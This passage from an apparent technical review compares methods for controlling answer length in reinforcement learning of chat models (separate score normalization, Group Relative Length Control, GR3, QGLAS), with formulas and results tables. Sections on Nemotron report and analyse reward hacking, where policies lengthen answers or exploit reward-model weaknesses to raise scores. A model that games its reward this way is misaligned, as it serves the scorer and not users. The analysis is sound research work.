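The writing score comes from a reward model, so its values need not have the same spread as the length and format scores. If a developer averages the raw scores, the one that varies most can dominate. Wu and colleagues therefore normalized each score separately, much as Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA later did, and averaged the resulting advantages:

final advantage = (length advantage + writing advantage + format advantage) ÷ 3

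Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, later worked out the effect of this change. If the scores are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one score and the ordinary GRPO advantage is:

correlation = standard deviation of that score ÷ standard deviation of the total

If two scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The scores' correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first score barely affects the advantage. Normalizing each score first makes both correlations 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71.

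They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote in English. When the two scores were normalized separately, readability rose only to 0.69, but accuracy improved slightly, to 0.66. A judge model preferred these translations to the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons, while it preferred the ordinary GRPO translations to the original model's in 35.6%.

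Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is less reliable. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Over five runs, none of the answers had the correct format, compared with an average of 76.3% under ordinary GRPO and 80.7% when they normalized each reward separately.

Separate normalization can magnify trivial differences. Suppose the lower limit is 2,700 words, and three of four essays reach it while the fourth has 2,673. The length scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, but the fourth essay's length advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had only ten words. A wider range or a minimum difference would avoid penalizing an essay so heavily for 27 missing words.

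### What else the long-form model needed

Wu and colleagues also tested how much their method gained from further pretraining on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and other writing, and from the thinking section, in which the model plans before it writes. The table shows results without the pretraining, then without both. In WritingBench, a judge scores writing from 1 to 10, with a separate score for length requirements. Arena-Write gives each model an Elo rating, which is higher for models that win more of their comparisons.

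| Version | WritingBench | Length requirements | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.69 | 8.5 | 1447 |
| Without further pretraining | 8.12 | 7.4 | 1221 |
| Without pretraining or thinking | 8.04 | 7.0 | 668 |

All three versions had the same length target, but the full method met length requirements much better. A reward can encourage a model to write 3,000 words, but the model also needs enough material to fill them. Planning made a large difference on Arena-Write and a small one on WritingBench. Because none of the three rewards was removed, these comparisons don't show how much the length score or the repetition penalty contributed.

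Reinforcement learning also worked better than fine-tuning the model on long example texts. Starting from the same further-pretrained model, reinforcement learning reached an Arena-Write rating of 1447, compared with 971 for fine-tuning. However, the Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which Wu and colleagues also used as the basis of their writing reward model. The judge and the reward model may share preferences, which would inflate the reinforcement learning rating. GPT-4.1 and human annotators also favored the trained model in separate comparisons, so shared preferences are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

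### Where a target length can come from

A reference length is most useful when good answers to the same request are similar in length. *How2Everything* makes this more likely by fixing the number of steps, which also helps the policy predict the target length, but people who ask a chatbot for instructions rarely say how many steps they want. The references are unusually brief because the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove optional details and limit each step to one main action. A beginner might need more explanation.

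Without a reference, a developer can estimate a length range, as Wu and colleagues did. Their instructions to QwQ-32B distinguish a request to write a thesis from a question about how to start one, which needs an answer of only 400 to 800 words. But such estimates are imprecise. The instructions limit each range to a width of 3,000 words, yet their example for an academic paper spans 4,000, from 6,000 to 10,000. If the estimate is wrong, the reward is wrong too, and the policy learns to write too much or too little.

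The best length is hardest to estimate for ordinary questions where it depends on the reader. An experienced baker who asks why their bread didn't rise may need only "Your yeast was probably dead", while a beginner may need to know how to test yeast and how warm the water should be. A single target would penalize one of these answers, even though each suits the person who asked.

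## Two general-purpose chat models: Nemotron 3 Nano and GLM-4.5

A general-purpose chat model receives requests of every kind, so its developers can rarely set a target length in advance. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, describes a method that compares answers to the same prompt and favors the shorter ones, so it needs no target length. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai, deals with answers that loop, mix languages or break their format. These faults are so rare that they seldom appear in ordinary training.

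### Sixteen answers in a circle

Nemotron 3 Nano usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. NVIDIA trained it on chat prompts using a *generative reward model*, which writes an assessment before it gives a score. The reward model has 235 billion parameters and was trained mainly on human preferences. Given a conversation and two candidate answers, it scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

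The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA compares each answer only with the next one, and the last with the first, which takes 16. Each answer appears once in the first position and once in the second, in case the reward model favors one position. An answer's *base reward* is the average of its two scores.

If two answers get the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie:

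first answer's score = helpfulness + (3.5 − ranking)

second answer's score = helpfulness + (ranking − 3.5)

If two answers both score 4 and the ranking is 2, their adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. This 3-point gap is wider than the gap between answers that initially scored 4 and 3, so a tie can affect training more than a difference in helpfulness.

The circular scheme saves computation, but it compares each answer with only two of the other 15. A mediocre answer may look better between two poor ones than between two excellent ones. Two later NVIDIA projects replaced this scheme. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, compare all pairs, which takes 7.5 times as many comparisons. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares every answer with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

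### Was the longer reasoning reward hacking?

When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with the base reward alone, its responses quickly became longer. Most of the added text was reasoning, and the reward model receives only the final answer, so NVIDIA calls the growth "different from reward hacking". The company compares it to the growth in DeepSeek-R1, which earned higher rewards by reasoning for longer, but adds that chat prompts usually don't need extensive reasoning.

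The argument rules out the simplest explanation, because a reward model that gives long text higher scores can't directly reward text it doesn't receive. But longer reasoning could help the policy plan answers that exploit the reward model, such as by adding headings or reassuring phrases that raise the score. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on whether the answers improved, which can't be determined from where the extra words appear.

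If the extra reasoning had no effect on the answers, the growth resembles the length inertia Tang and colleagues observed, where length increased because nothing penalized it. NVIDIA doesn't report testing this, but it could cut the reasoning short and have both the reward model and independent judges score the resulting answers. If neither score fell, the extra reasoning was unnecessary. If only the reward model's score fell, the policy had probably been exploiting the reward model.

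The later *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in reward models, especially those that are smaller or less capable. Generative reward models reduce the problem, but substantial failures remain. Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model was about seven times the size of the policy, which makes exploitation less likely.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a small model for voice assistants and game characters, found that both the reasoning and the final answers grew considerably longer. NVIDIA's earlier argument doesn't cover the longer answers, which the reward model does receive. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) calls length growth in similar chat training "severe reward hacking" because the model could raise its reward by writing unnecessarily long responses.

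Waste seems the more likely explanation for most of Nemotron 3 Nano's length growth, because NVIDIA thought the prompts needed little reasoning. But NVIDIA attributes the growth only "mostly" to the reasoning, and its remedy penalizes long answers as strongly as long reasoning.

### How Group Relative Length Control works

The remedy, *Group Relative Length Control*, has two parts. The first adjusts every response's reward according to its length relative to the others in its group. NVIDIA calculates a weight for the reasoning and another for the answer, each with the same formula:

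weight = 1 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

centered weight = weight − average weight in the group

reward = base reward + 0.5 × centered reasoning weight + 0.5 × centered answer weight

The table applies this to four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, leaving the reasoning aside.

| Answer length (tokens) | Weight | Centered weight | Adjustment to reward |
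|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| 200 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| 300 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| 400 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The separate weights prevent the length of the reasoning from dominating the adjustment. If the reasoning ran to 4,000 tokens and the answer to 400, a single weight based on the total would hardly change with the answer's length. Centering makes the adjustments add up to zero, but it does not affect training because GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward.

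The second part is a bonus of 0.5 for the response with the shortest answer, if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. In a group of 16, roughly the best four responses meet this threshold. The response with the shortest reasoning can earn another 0.5 under the same condition. The 100-token answer in the table gets a total adjustment for answer length of +0.75 if its response meets the threshold, and +0.25 otherwise. If it misses the threshold, no other answer receives the bonus.

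NVIDIA says this condition keeps the model from learning to write short, poor answers. But it applies only to the bonus, while the first part favors short responses of any quality. A response with both the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer gains a full point relative to one with the longest of each. If the shorter response had a base reward of 3.0 and the longer one 3.5, the shorter one would end up half a point higher despite being worse.

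The method also responds only to relative length. Answers of 100, 101, 102 and 103 tokens receive the same adjustments as those in the table, although no reader would notice the difference. If all four have the same base reward and reasoning length, and none earns a bonus, GRPO gives the shortest an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34. A fixed limit like KuaiRP's has no effect once every answer is short enough, but this method keeps favoring the shorter answer, even among short answers, until shortening loses more in quality than it gains from the adjustment.

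A single very long answer shrinks the differences between the other answers' adjustments. With lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 4,000 tokens, the adjustments are +0.13, +0.12, +0.11 and −0.37. The longest answer receives a clear penalty, but the 100-token answer's adjustment is only 0.02 higher than the 300-token one's.

### The reported 30% reduction

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training "without sacrificing accuracy". It doesn't say how it measured verbosity, how much of the reduction came from the reasoning, or which accuracy scores it compared.

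The report includes controlled comparisons of an easy-to-hard task order with a random one, and of reinforcement learning with longer fine-tuning. For length control, it presents no matching run with the base reward alone, no run with only one of the two parts, and no graph of length during training. The finished model averaged 67.65 on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 57.80 for a Qwen3 model of similar size, but this doesn't show what it would have scored without length control.

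The method may reduce the quality gained from training, though NVIDIA's brief account doesn't show this. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the method on two other models. At about 31.5% compression, it kept only 74.9% and 68.3% of the quality gained from training without length control.

### Length control in later Nemotron models

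Yang and colleagues used the same adjustment and bonus in March 2026 to train Nemotron-Cascade 2, which started from the same pretrained model as Nemotron 3 Nano. They say the method effectively limited the rapid growth in tokens, but give no figures. The new model averaged 83.5 on the second version of Arena-Hard, compared with 67.7 for Nemotron 3 Nano. Its fine-tuning data and several training stages also differed, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of length control.

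The next stage used a judge model's score to train the model to answer questions about long documents. Length became a problem again, and Yang and colleagues stopped this stage after about 30 steps because the number of generated tokens rose rapidly beyond that point.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lets users choose shorter reasoning through a low-effort mode. NVIDIA introduced this mode with fine-tuning examples, then converted 2% of its reinforcement learning prompts, later 1%, to low effort. For these prompts, the reward depended on correctness and the number of tokens. The prompts covered only mathematics, science and, at first, coding, but the mode improved on a wide range of tests.

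For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used only "a small amount of reasoning length penalty" in chat training. It also penalized long reasoning when training the reward model, because shorter assessments speed up the whole process.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* needed stronger measures, so NVIDIA increased the relative length penalties for both reasoning and answers. In its other training tasks, it switched off *overlong filtering*, which excludes responses cut off at the length limit from the update. The filter lets the policy run over the limit without penalty, whereas a cut-off response can count as a failure when the filter is off.

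NVIDIA found that these measures controlled length, but that alternating between stricter and looser settings gave better accuracy while still keeping responses shorter. The report gives no figures comparing the alternating schedule with a constant one. The finished model wrote fewer tokens on average than Gemma 4 E4B, the model it started from, and had a higher average score across 21 tests. On NVIDIA's own brevity test, which averages answer quality and conciseness, it scored 82.52, against 79.99 for Gemma.

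### A penalty on long, failed answers

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used a narrower penalty. Working at the data company Surge AI, they trained separate versions of NVIDIA's model on five kinds of task. One version learned to follow requests with many requirements, for which a judge model checked each answer against a list. The reward was:

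reward = (share of requirements met + 0.5 if the answer meets all of them) ÷ 1.5

An answer longer than 32,768 tokens was penalized if its reward was at or below its group's average. The deduction reached its maximum of 0.25 at 49,152 tokens, which is worth almost four requirements on a list of ten. Long answers with above-average rewards lost nothing. The cosine reward, by contrast, favored longer wrong answers.

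Whether an answer counts as "failed" depends on the others in its group. An answer that meets nine of ten requirements fails if the others meet all ten, and a long, poor answer avoids the penalty if most of the others are worse. Late in training, Mehta and Chen also added a small term based on relative length.

The trained version scored 4.5 to 8.3 points higher than the original on four tests of instruction following. But on the 11 tests with token records, the five trained versions used 1.23 to 2.07 times as many tokens as the original. Those records cover at least three of the four instruction-following tests, so even the version with the penalty produced longer answers than the original. A threshold of 32,768 tokens can deter extremely long answers, but it doesn't affect an answer that grows from 2,000 tokens to 3,000. Since there was no run without the penalty, we can't tell how much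 longer the answers would have been without it.

### Why rare faults are hard to penalize

GLM-4.5's last stage of post-training, called general reinforcement learning, covers overall quality, instruction following and tool use. It also includes *pathology RL*, which targets excessive repetition, language mixing and formatting mistakes. According to *GLM-4.5*, penalties for these faults work in ordinary training but use samples inefficiently, because the faults often occur in less than 1% of outputs. The developers therefore collected prompts highly likely to trigger the faults and applied the penalties on those prompts.

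Under GRPO, when faults are this rare, most groups provide no training signal about them. The table shows how often a group of eight contains both faulty and clean answers, assuming the answers are independent.

| Chance that an answer has the fault | Groups with both faulty and clean answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
| 30% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Useful groups are about 12 times as common on prompts with a 30% fault rate as on prompts with a 1% rate. Prompts work best when the policy fails on them about half the time, and those that nearly always trigger the fault are as uninformative as those that rarely do.

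This approach works only if the faults are concentrated on certain prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50 makes the model loop in 40% of its answers, and the others never do. The overall rate is 0.8%, and with random selection, 98% of the answers are to prompts that never cause looping. But if every prompt had the same 0.8% rate, selecting particular prompts wouldn't help.

*GLM-4.5* doesn't explain how its developers found the prompts, and it doesn't give a formula for the penalties or the fault rates before and after training. One possible method is to sample eight answers to each prompt and check them with a rule that detects repeated n-grams. A prompt with a 40% fault rate would produce at least one loop in eight answers about 98% of the time, and one with a 1% rate about 8% of the time. Testing the failed prompts again would then remove most of those that had failed by chance.

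The report mentions a second measure that may reduce repetition. When training on code, the developers weighted every token equally in the update, rather than every answer. They say this suppressed repetitive and overly simple samples, but their published comparison, on a smaller model, shows only that training was faster.

NVIDIA has also chosen training data based on its models' failures. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it tested the model after each round of chat training and collected prompts that targeted the weaknesses it found. The chat training data for Nemotron 3.5 Super put more emphasis on language mixing, one of the three faults in GLM-4.5.

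Training can also penalize a fault more heavily each time it occurs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes this approach for a specialist video model. If a response doesn't contain exactly one properly marked reasoning section, its advantage is set to −5, regardless of the other responses in the group. Under ordinary GRPO, a single failure among 16 pass-or-fail results gets an advantage of −3.87. The fixed value also penalizes the fault when every response has it, but has no effect when none does.

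### A steady drift and an occasional failure

Length differs within almost every group, so a length reward can work on ordinary prompts. Its strength is hard to set, since some long responses are useful. The GLM-4.5 paper reports that training with shorter length limits first caused a drop in reasoning performance that later training at the full limit of 64,000 tokens didn't reverse. The goal for looping is simple, because hardly any user wants an answer that never stops repeating itself, but it is difficult to find enough examples.

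A length reward can penalize some loops as a side effect. A looping response is often the longest in its group, so Group Relative Length Control lowers its reward, even if the loop is in the reasoning and the reward model never receives it. But the penalty is no greater than for an equally long response full of useful detail, and a short loop may not be penalized at all.

Detecting a change in looping also takes more test answers than detecting a change in length. A 30% change in average length is usually easy to see in a few hundred answers. But if training halves the looping rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test of 1,000 answers before and after would find about 10 loops and then 5, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers each time, the expected counts are 100 and 50, which is enough to show a real improvement.

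## Adding, multiplying or adjusting afterwards: how length enters the score

Group Relative Length Control adds its length adjustment to the quality score, and GRPO then computes advantages from the total. Another method for chat training, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3, March 2026), multiplies the quality score by a length factor. A third, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS, September 2026), computes advantages from quality alone and then adjusts them for length.

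### How an added length term rewards brevity alone

Suppose four answers to a prompt are all worthless, with a quality score of 0, and a rule gives them length scores of 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, from shortest to longest. If the developer adds the two scores, the shortest answer gets an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34, so the policy learns to write shorter worthless answers. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.01 doesn't change these advantages, because they are divided by the standard deviation of the four combined scores, which shrinks by the same factor.

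*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the paper that introduced GR3, derives the general formula. R is an answer's quality score, S is its length score (higher for shorter answers) and λ is the weight on length. Within the group, μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation and cov(R, S) is the covariance, which is positive if shorter answers tend to be better.

advantage when added = [(R − μR) + λ × (S − μS)] ÷ √(σR² + λ²σS² + 2λ × cov(R, S))

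Length has the same weight λ in the score whether the answer is excellent or useless. When the quality scores in a group are close together, length largely determines the advantages.

In the paper's experiments, the policy rapidly shortened its answers and the quality score fell at every weight the researchers tried. Training also collapsed with the added length term from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

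### What multiplication changes

If the reward is R × S, the four worthless answers all get 0 and the group is silent. The paper's second formula describes the general case:

advantage when multiplied = [R × (S − μS) + μS × (R − μR) − cov(R, S)] ÷ (standard deviation of R × S)

The length term (S − μS) is now multiplied by R, so length matters more for good answers than for bad ones. The researchers conclude that length control is weak while quality is low and strengthens as the answers improve.

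This protection is partial, because GRPO rescales the rewards, which cancels a low but nonzero quality score just as it cancelled the low weight. If the four answers have a quality of 0.1 instead of 0, their rewards are 0.075, 0.050, 0.025 and 0, and the shortest again gets an advantage of +1.34.

When quality differs within the group, multiplying by a length factor limits how much lost quality brevity can offset. A 10% higher length factor offsets a loss of about 0.08 points from a quality score of 0.9, but only about 0.01 from a score of 0.1. An added term would offset the same loss in both cases.

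With pass-or-fail scores, multiplication is the same as gating, since a failed answer gets 0 at any length. With graded scores, gating needs a threshold, and the researchers found that none of the thresholds they tried worked well in chat. The resulting policies scored lower on quality than those trained with plain GRPO, and their answers became shorter than before training. They blame the sudden jump at the threshold. If answers above 0.5 lose 0.25 for their length and answers below it lose nothing, improving an answer from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers its reward from 0.49 to 0.26.

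Multiplication works only if the quality score can't be negative. If two bad answers both score −2, a length factor of 0.85 gives the shorter one −1.7 and a factor of 0.60 gives the longer one −1.2, so the longer answer would win. Many reward models produce negative scores, which a developer has to convert to non-negative values before multiplying.

### The formula and its one setting

GR3 compares each answer's length with the average length in its group:

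reward = quality score ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length)

The researchers used an α of 0.33 for mathematics and code but only 0.00133 for chat. The table shows the factor that multiplies the quality score.

| Length | α = 0.33 | α = 0.00133 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 0.858 | 0.9993 |
| Average | 0.752 | 0.9987 |
| Twice the average | 0.602 | 0.9973 |

Dividing by the average length avoids a weakness of Group Relative Length Control, which treats a group of answers ranging from 100 to 103 tokens like one ranging from 100 to 400. In GR3, even with an α of 0.33, a 103-token answer needs a quality score only about 0.7% higher to beat a 100-token answer.

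To set α, the researchers imagine an answer with the group's highest quality score and exactly average length. Its reward should be no lower than the group's average reward:

highest quality score ÷ (1 + α) ≥ average reward in the group

They test several values early in training and keep the largest one that meets this condition in about 99.9% of groups. In mathematics, weakening the penalty stopped helping at an α of around 0.33. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 with an α of 1.0, 45.2% with 0.33 and 43.2% with 0.1.

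No value of α can guarantee the stricter condition that every top-scoring answer keeps a positive advantage. If nearly all the answers share the top score, the longer ones fall below the average however small α is. If all the answers share the top score, even the milder condition fails. With an α of 0.33, two perfect answers of 100 and 300 tokens get 0.858 and 0.669, an average of 0.764, while a perfect answer of 200 tokens would get 0.752. GR3 therefore discards such groups.

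### Results on chat

For the chat experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3 4B and 8B without a thinking section. They scored each answer with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and converted the difference between that score and a reference answer's score into a number between 0 and 1. The AlpacaEval scores reported here are adjusted for length, unlike the Arena-Hard scores.

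| Model and training | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| 4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| 4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| 8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| 8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| 8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the 8B model's answers on Arena-Hard, while GR3 left it almost unchanged and scored 2.2 points higher. If the judge favors long answers, the lack of a length adjustment puts GR3 at a disadvantage in this comparison.

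With plain GRPO, the 4B model's answers on AlpacaEval became 2.7 times as long, and its score fell by 6.2 points. The model would have seemed much better on Arena-Hard alone. The paper reports no repeated chat runs, so the small differences between GR3 and plain GRPO could be due to chance, but the differences in length are far too large for that.

Results in mathematics were similar. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% with 8,582 tokens when trained with GR3, and 44.7% with 12,540 tokens when trained with plain GRPO.

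An α of 0.00133 could halve the length of chat answers even though an answer of twice the average length loses only about 0.1% more than an average one. This is probably because the S-shaped curve that converts the reward model's scores flattens near 1. If two answers lead the reference by 1 and 3 points, their quality scores are 0.73 and 0.95, and the length factor can't change their order. If they lead by 8 and 10 points, the scores are 0.99966 and 0.99995, and the better answer loses its lead if it is longer by as little as 22% of the group's average length.

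Length would therefore matter little at first and much more once the policy clearly outperformed the reference answers. This fits the researchers' observation that answers first grew longer and then shrank during chat training. They attribute the pattern to GR3 itself, which they say secures quality first and then removes excess text.

### How the better answer can lose

Weng and colleagues, who developed QGLAS, object to any change to the reward before GRPO computes the advantages, because an answer's length can then decide whether training encourages or discourages it.

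Suppose one answer has a quality score of 0.9 and 200 tokens, and another has 0.8 and 100 tokens. On quality alone, their advantages are +1 and −1. GR3 with an α of 0.33 divides the scores by 1.44 and 1.22, which gives rewards of 0.625 and 0.656. The advantages swap, and training discourages the higher-quality answer. The swap happens at any α above about 0.21, so it would not happen at GR3's own chat setting of 0.00133.

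An answer's advantage can also change sign even when its own reward stays the same. With quality scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the middle answer is slightly above the average of 0.67. If the best answer gets a bonus of 0.3 for brevity, the average rises to 0.77 and the middle answer falls below it.

To see how often this happens, Weng and colleagues applied GR3 with an α of 0.3 to stored groups of answers from training and counted the advantages that changed sign. They then converted the graded scores to pass or fail, using four cutoffs, and counted again.

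| Source of the quality score | Graded scores | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Judge with a checklist | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Judge giving an overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Pass-or-fail scores leave a wide gap between good and bad answers. If half the group passes, a passing answer has to be more than five times the average length before GR3 lowers its reward below the average. Graded scores often differ by only a few hundredths, which a modest difference in length can outweigh. A length reward that works well in mathematics may therefore do more harm in chat.

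### Adjusting the advantage afterwards

QGLAS lets quality decide the sign of each advantage and uses length only to strengthen some of the positive ones:

1. The program computes every advantage from the quality scores alone.
2. It selects the answers with positive advantages and calculates their average length.
3. Each selected answer that is shorter than this average earns a bonus, which grows with the difference and reaches its maximum when the answer is 50% shorter.
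4. The program adds the bonus to the answer's advantage and leaves all other advantages unchanged.

The size of the bonus depends on how clearly quality separates the answers:

maximum bonus = 0.6 × overall spread − 0.3 × spread among the selected answers

The overall spread is the highest quality score in the group minus the 25th percentile. The spread among the selected answers is their highest score minus their lowest. Brevity counts for more when the good answers are nearly equal and for less when one is clearly better. This form of the rule applies when the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

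The next table compares GR3 and QGLAS on four invented answers. The overall spread is 0.225 and the selected answers differ by 0.1, so the maximum bonus is 0.105.

| Quality score | Tokens | Advantage from quality | GR3 (α = 0.3) | QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | +0.150 | −0.016 | +0.150 |
| 0.8 | 100 | +0.050 | +0.089 | +0.155 |
| 0.7 | 100 | −0.050 | +0.005 | −0.050 |
| 0.6 | 100 | −0.150 | −0.078 | −0.150 |

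GR3 discourages the best answer and slightly encourages a below-average one. QGLAS encourages both good answers, with a small preference for the shorter.

QGLAS can still change the order of two good answers, as it does here. It did so in 1.9% to 3.5% of pairs in stored training groups, depending on the source of the quality score, and mostly where the scores were close.

### Quality after a 30% cut

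Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 13,000 open-ended prompts. They used the same reward model as the GR3 experiments and a variant of GRPO called GSPO. They set the strength of each length-control method so that answers were about 30% shorter than those from models trained on quality alone.

They tested the models on IFBench, which measures how well answers follow precise instructions, and on the hard prompts and creative writing tasks of Arena-Hard v2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the average score each method kept. The Qwen3-4B results are averages over three training runs.

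| Qwen3-4B | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average | Tokens | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.22 | 15.63 | 16.53 | 20.46 | 3,792 | – |
| Quality only | 26.89 | 21.03 | 48.20 | 32.04 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR3 | 25.07 | 17.07 | 45.47 | 29.20 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| Group Relative Length Control | 24.78 | 20.13 | 42.50 | 29.14 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 25.96 | 20.40 | 50.47 | 32.28 | 2,845 | 102.0% |

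On GLM-4.7-Flash, with one run per method, QGLAS kept 98.4% of the gain and GR3 kept 70.2%, slightly more than Group Relative Length Control.

GR3 multiplies the score by a length term and Group Relative Length Control adds one, yet their averages are almost the same. In this experiment, whether the term was added or multiplied mattered much less than the restrictions QGLAS places on the length bonus. The added term didn't cause a collapse, perhaps because Group Relative Length Control gives its bonus only to answers with high quality scores.

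Creative writing accounts for about 91% of Qwen3-4B's gain, so the average hides differences between tasks. On the hard prompts, GR3 kept only 27% of the improvement, compared with 83% for Group Relative Length Control and 88% for QGLAS, but GR3 did better than Group Relative Length Control on creative writing.

Several checks support QGLAS's lead. It had a higher average than both other methods in all three runs, and a second judge model ranked the methods in the same order. When the judge compared answers directly, QGLAS scored 58.7 against GR3 on the hard prompts and 65.9 on creative writing, where 50 means no preference.

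On the hard prompts, adjusting the scores for length reduced the lead of the model trained only for quality over the original model from 5.4 points to 1.6. After the adjustment, QGLAS scored 17.3, the quality-only model 16.6 and the original model 15.0. GR3 scored 14.1, lower than before training.

### How much of the loss comes from reversals?

Weng and colleagues also trained three modified versions of GR3 that changed an advantage only when length had flipped its sign. Setting that advantage to zero raised the share of the gain kept from 75.5% to 86.8%. Restoring the original sign but keeping GR3's magnitude gave 83.6%, and restoring the original advantage completely gave 80.0%. All three versions produced answers about as short as unmodified GR3's.

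The reversals therefore probably caused part of the loss, but even the best correction closed less than half of the gap to QGLAS. Surprisingly, discarding an answer worked better than restoring its correct advantage. The differences between the corrections may be due to chance, because unmodified GR3 varied between runs by about 4 percentage points of the gain and the researchers report no repeated runs of the corrected versions.

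They also removed parts of QGLAS one at a time. Compression stayed between 30% and 34% in every version below.

| Version of QGLAS | Gain kept |
|---|---|
| Complete | 102.0% |
| Bonus added to the reward instead of the advantage | 87.9% |
| Longer answers also penalized | 83.4% |
| Fixed bonus strength | 82.0% |
| Below-average answers also eligible | 74.6% |
| First, second and fourth changes together | 60.0% |

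Letting poor answers earn the bonus did the most harm of any single change. Moving the bonus from the advantage to the reward did the least, although this change most directly separates QGLAS from the other two methods. The version with a fixed bonus strength never reverses the sign of an advantage, yet it lost more quality than the version that changed the reward, in which about 1% of the advantages changed sign. Preserving signs is evidently not enough if the bonus is too strong for groups whose answers differ clearly in quality.

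### When the quality score points the wrong way

QGLAS preserves the direction set by the quality score even when the score is wrong. Training on quality alone lowered IFBench from 29.22 to 26.89 on Qwen3-4B and from 53.00 to 40.11 on GLM-4.7-Flash. QGLAS lowered it by about one more point on both models, so the reward model caused most of the decline.

Qwen3-4B improved on the same test when the quality score came from other sources, reaching 33.11 with a checklist judge and 32.88 with a judge that gave an overall score. Adding QGLAS changed these results by at most 0.3 points and shortened the answers by 28% to 29%.

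The same dependence could limit QGLAS if a reward model scores long answers much higher. Padded answers would then have positive advantages, and because QGLAS never penalizes an answer for being long, it could only favor the shortest padded ones. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a poor quality score is a separate problem. Their experiments don't test this case, because quality-only training lengthened answers by only about 10%, whereas it at least doubled their length in the GR3 experiments.

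### Does GR3 cost quality or not?

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes GR3 as "lossless", while Weng and colleagues found that the method lost a quarter or more of the gain. Differences in how far each study shortened the answers explain much of this conflict.

In the original study, GR3 kept the 8B model's answers near their starting length, so it only removed growth that training would have caused. Weng and colleagues' GR3 model, by contrast, averaged 2,824 tokens, about 26% fewer than before any training. These counts include the thinking section, so the cut may have removed useful reasoning, whereas the models in the original chat experiments had no thinking section to shorten.

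In Weng and colleagues' experiments, GR3 with a lower α of 0.1 averaged 3,477 tokens, 8% below the starting length, and kept 94.1% of the gain. The shortfall from 100% could be chance. GR3 may therefore lose little of the gain when it only undoes length growth, and considerably more when a developer wants answers shorter than the original model's. QGLAS still did better at mild settings, keeping 111.3% of the gain with 3,629 tokens.

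The tuning also differed, so Weng and colleagues didn't reproduce GR3's original chat setup. Their main comparison used an α of 0.3, about 225 times the original setting. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because α had to be larger to have any effect after they stretched the quality scores to keep them from bunching near 1.

Their results are evidence against GR3's way of choosing α. Every value they tried, up to 0.6, met the calibration condition in at least 99.9% of groups. The procedure is to choose the largest such value, but at 0.6 the model kept only 45.4% of the gain. The condition protects only a hypothetical answer of average length, so real answers that are good but long can still be penalized.

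Each team found that its own method worked best, and each had reason to tune that method carefully. Weng and colleagues' comparison is stronger because it uses equal lengths and repeated runs. A useful next test would be to train QGLAS in the original GR3 setting, where answers doubled in length.

### Normalizing each score separately

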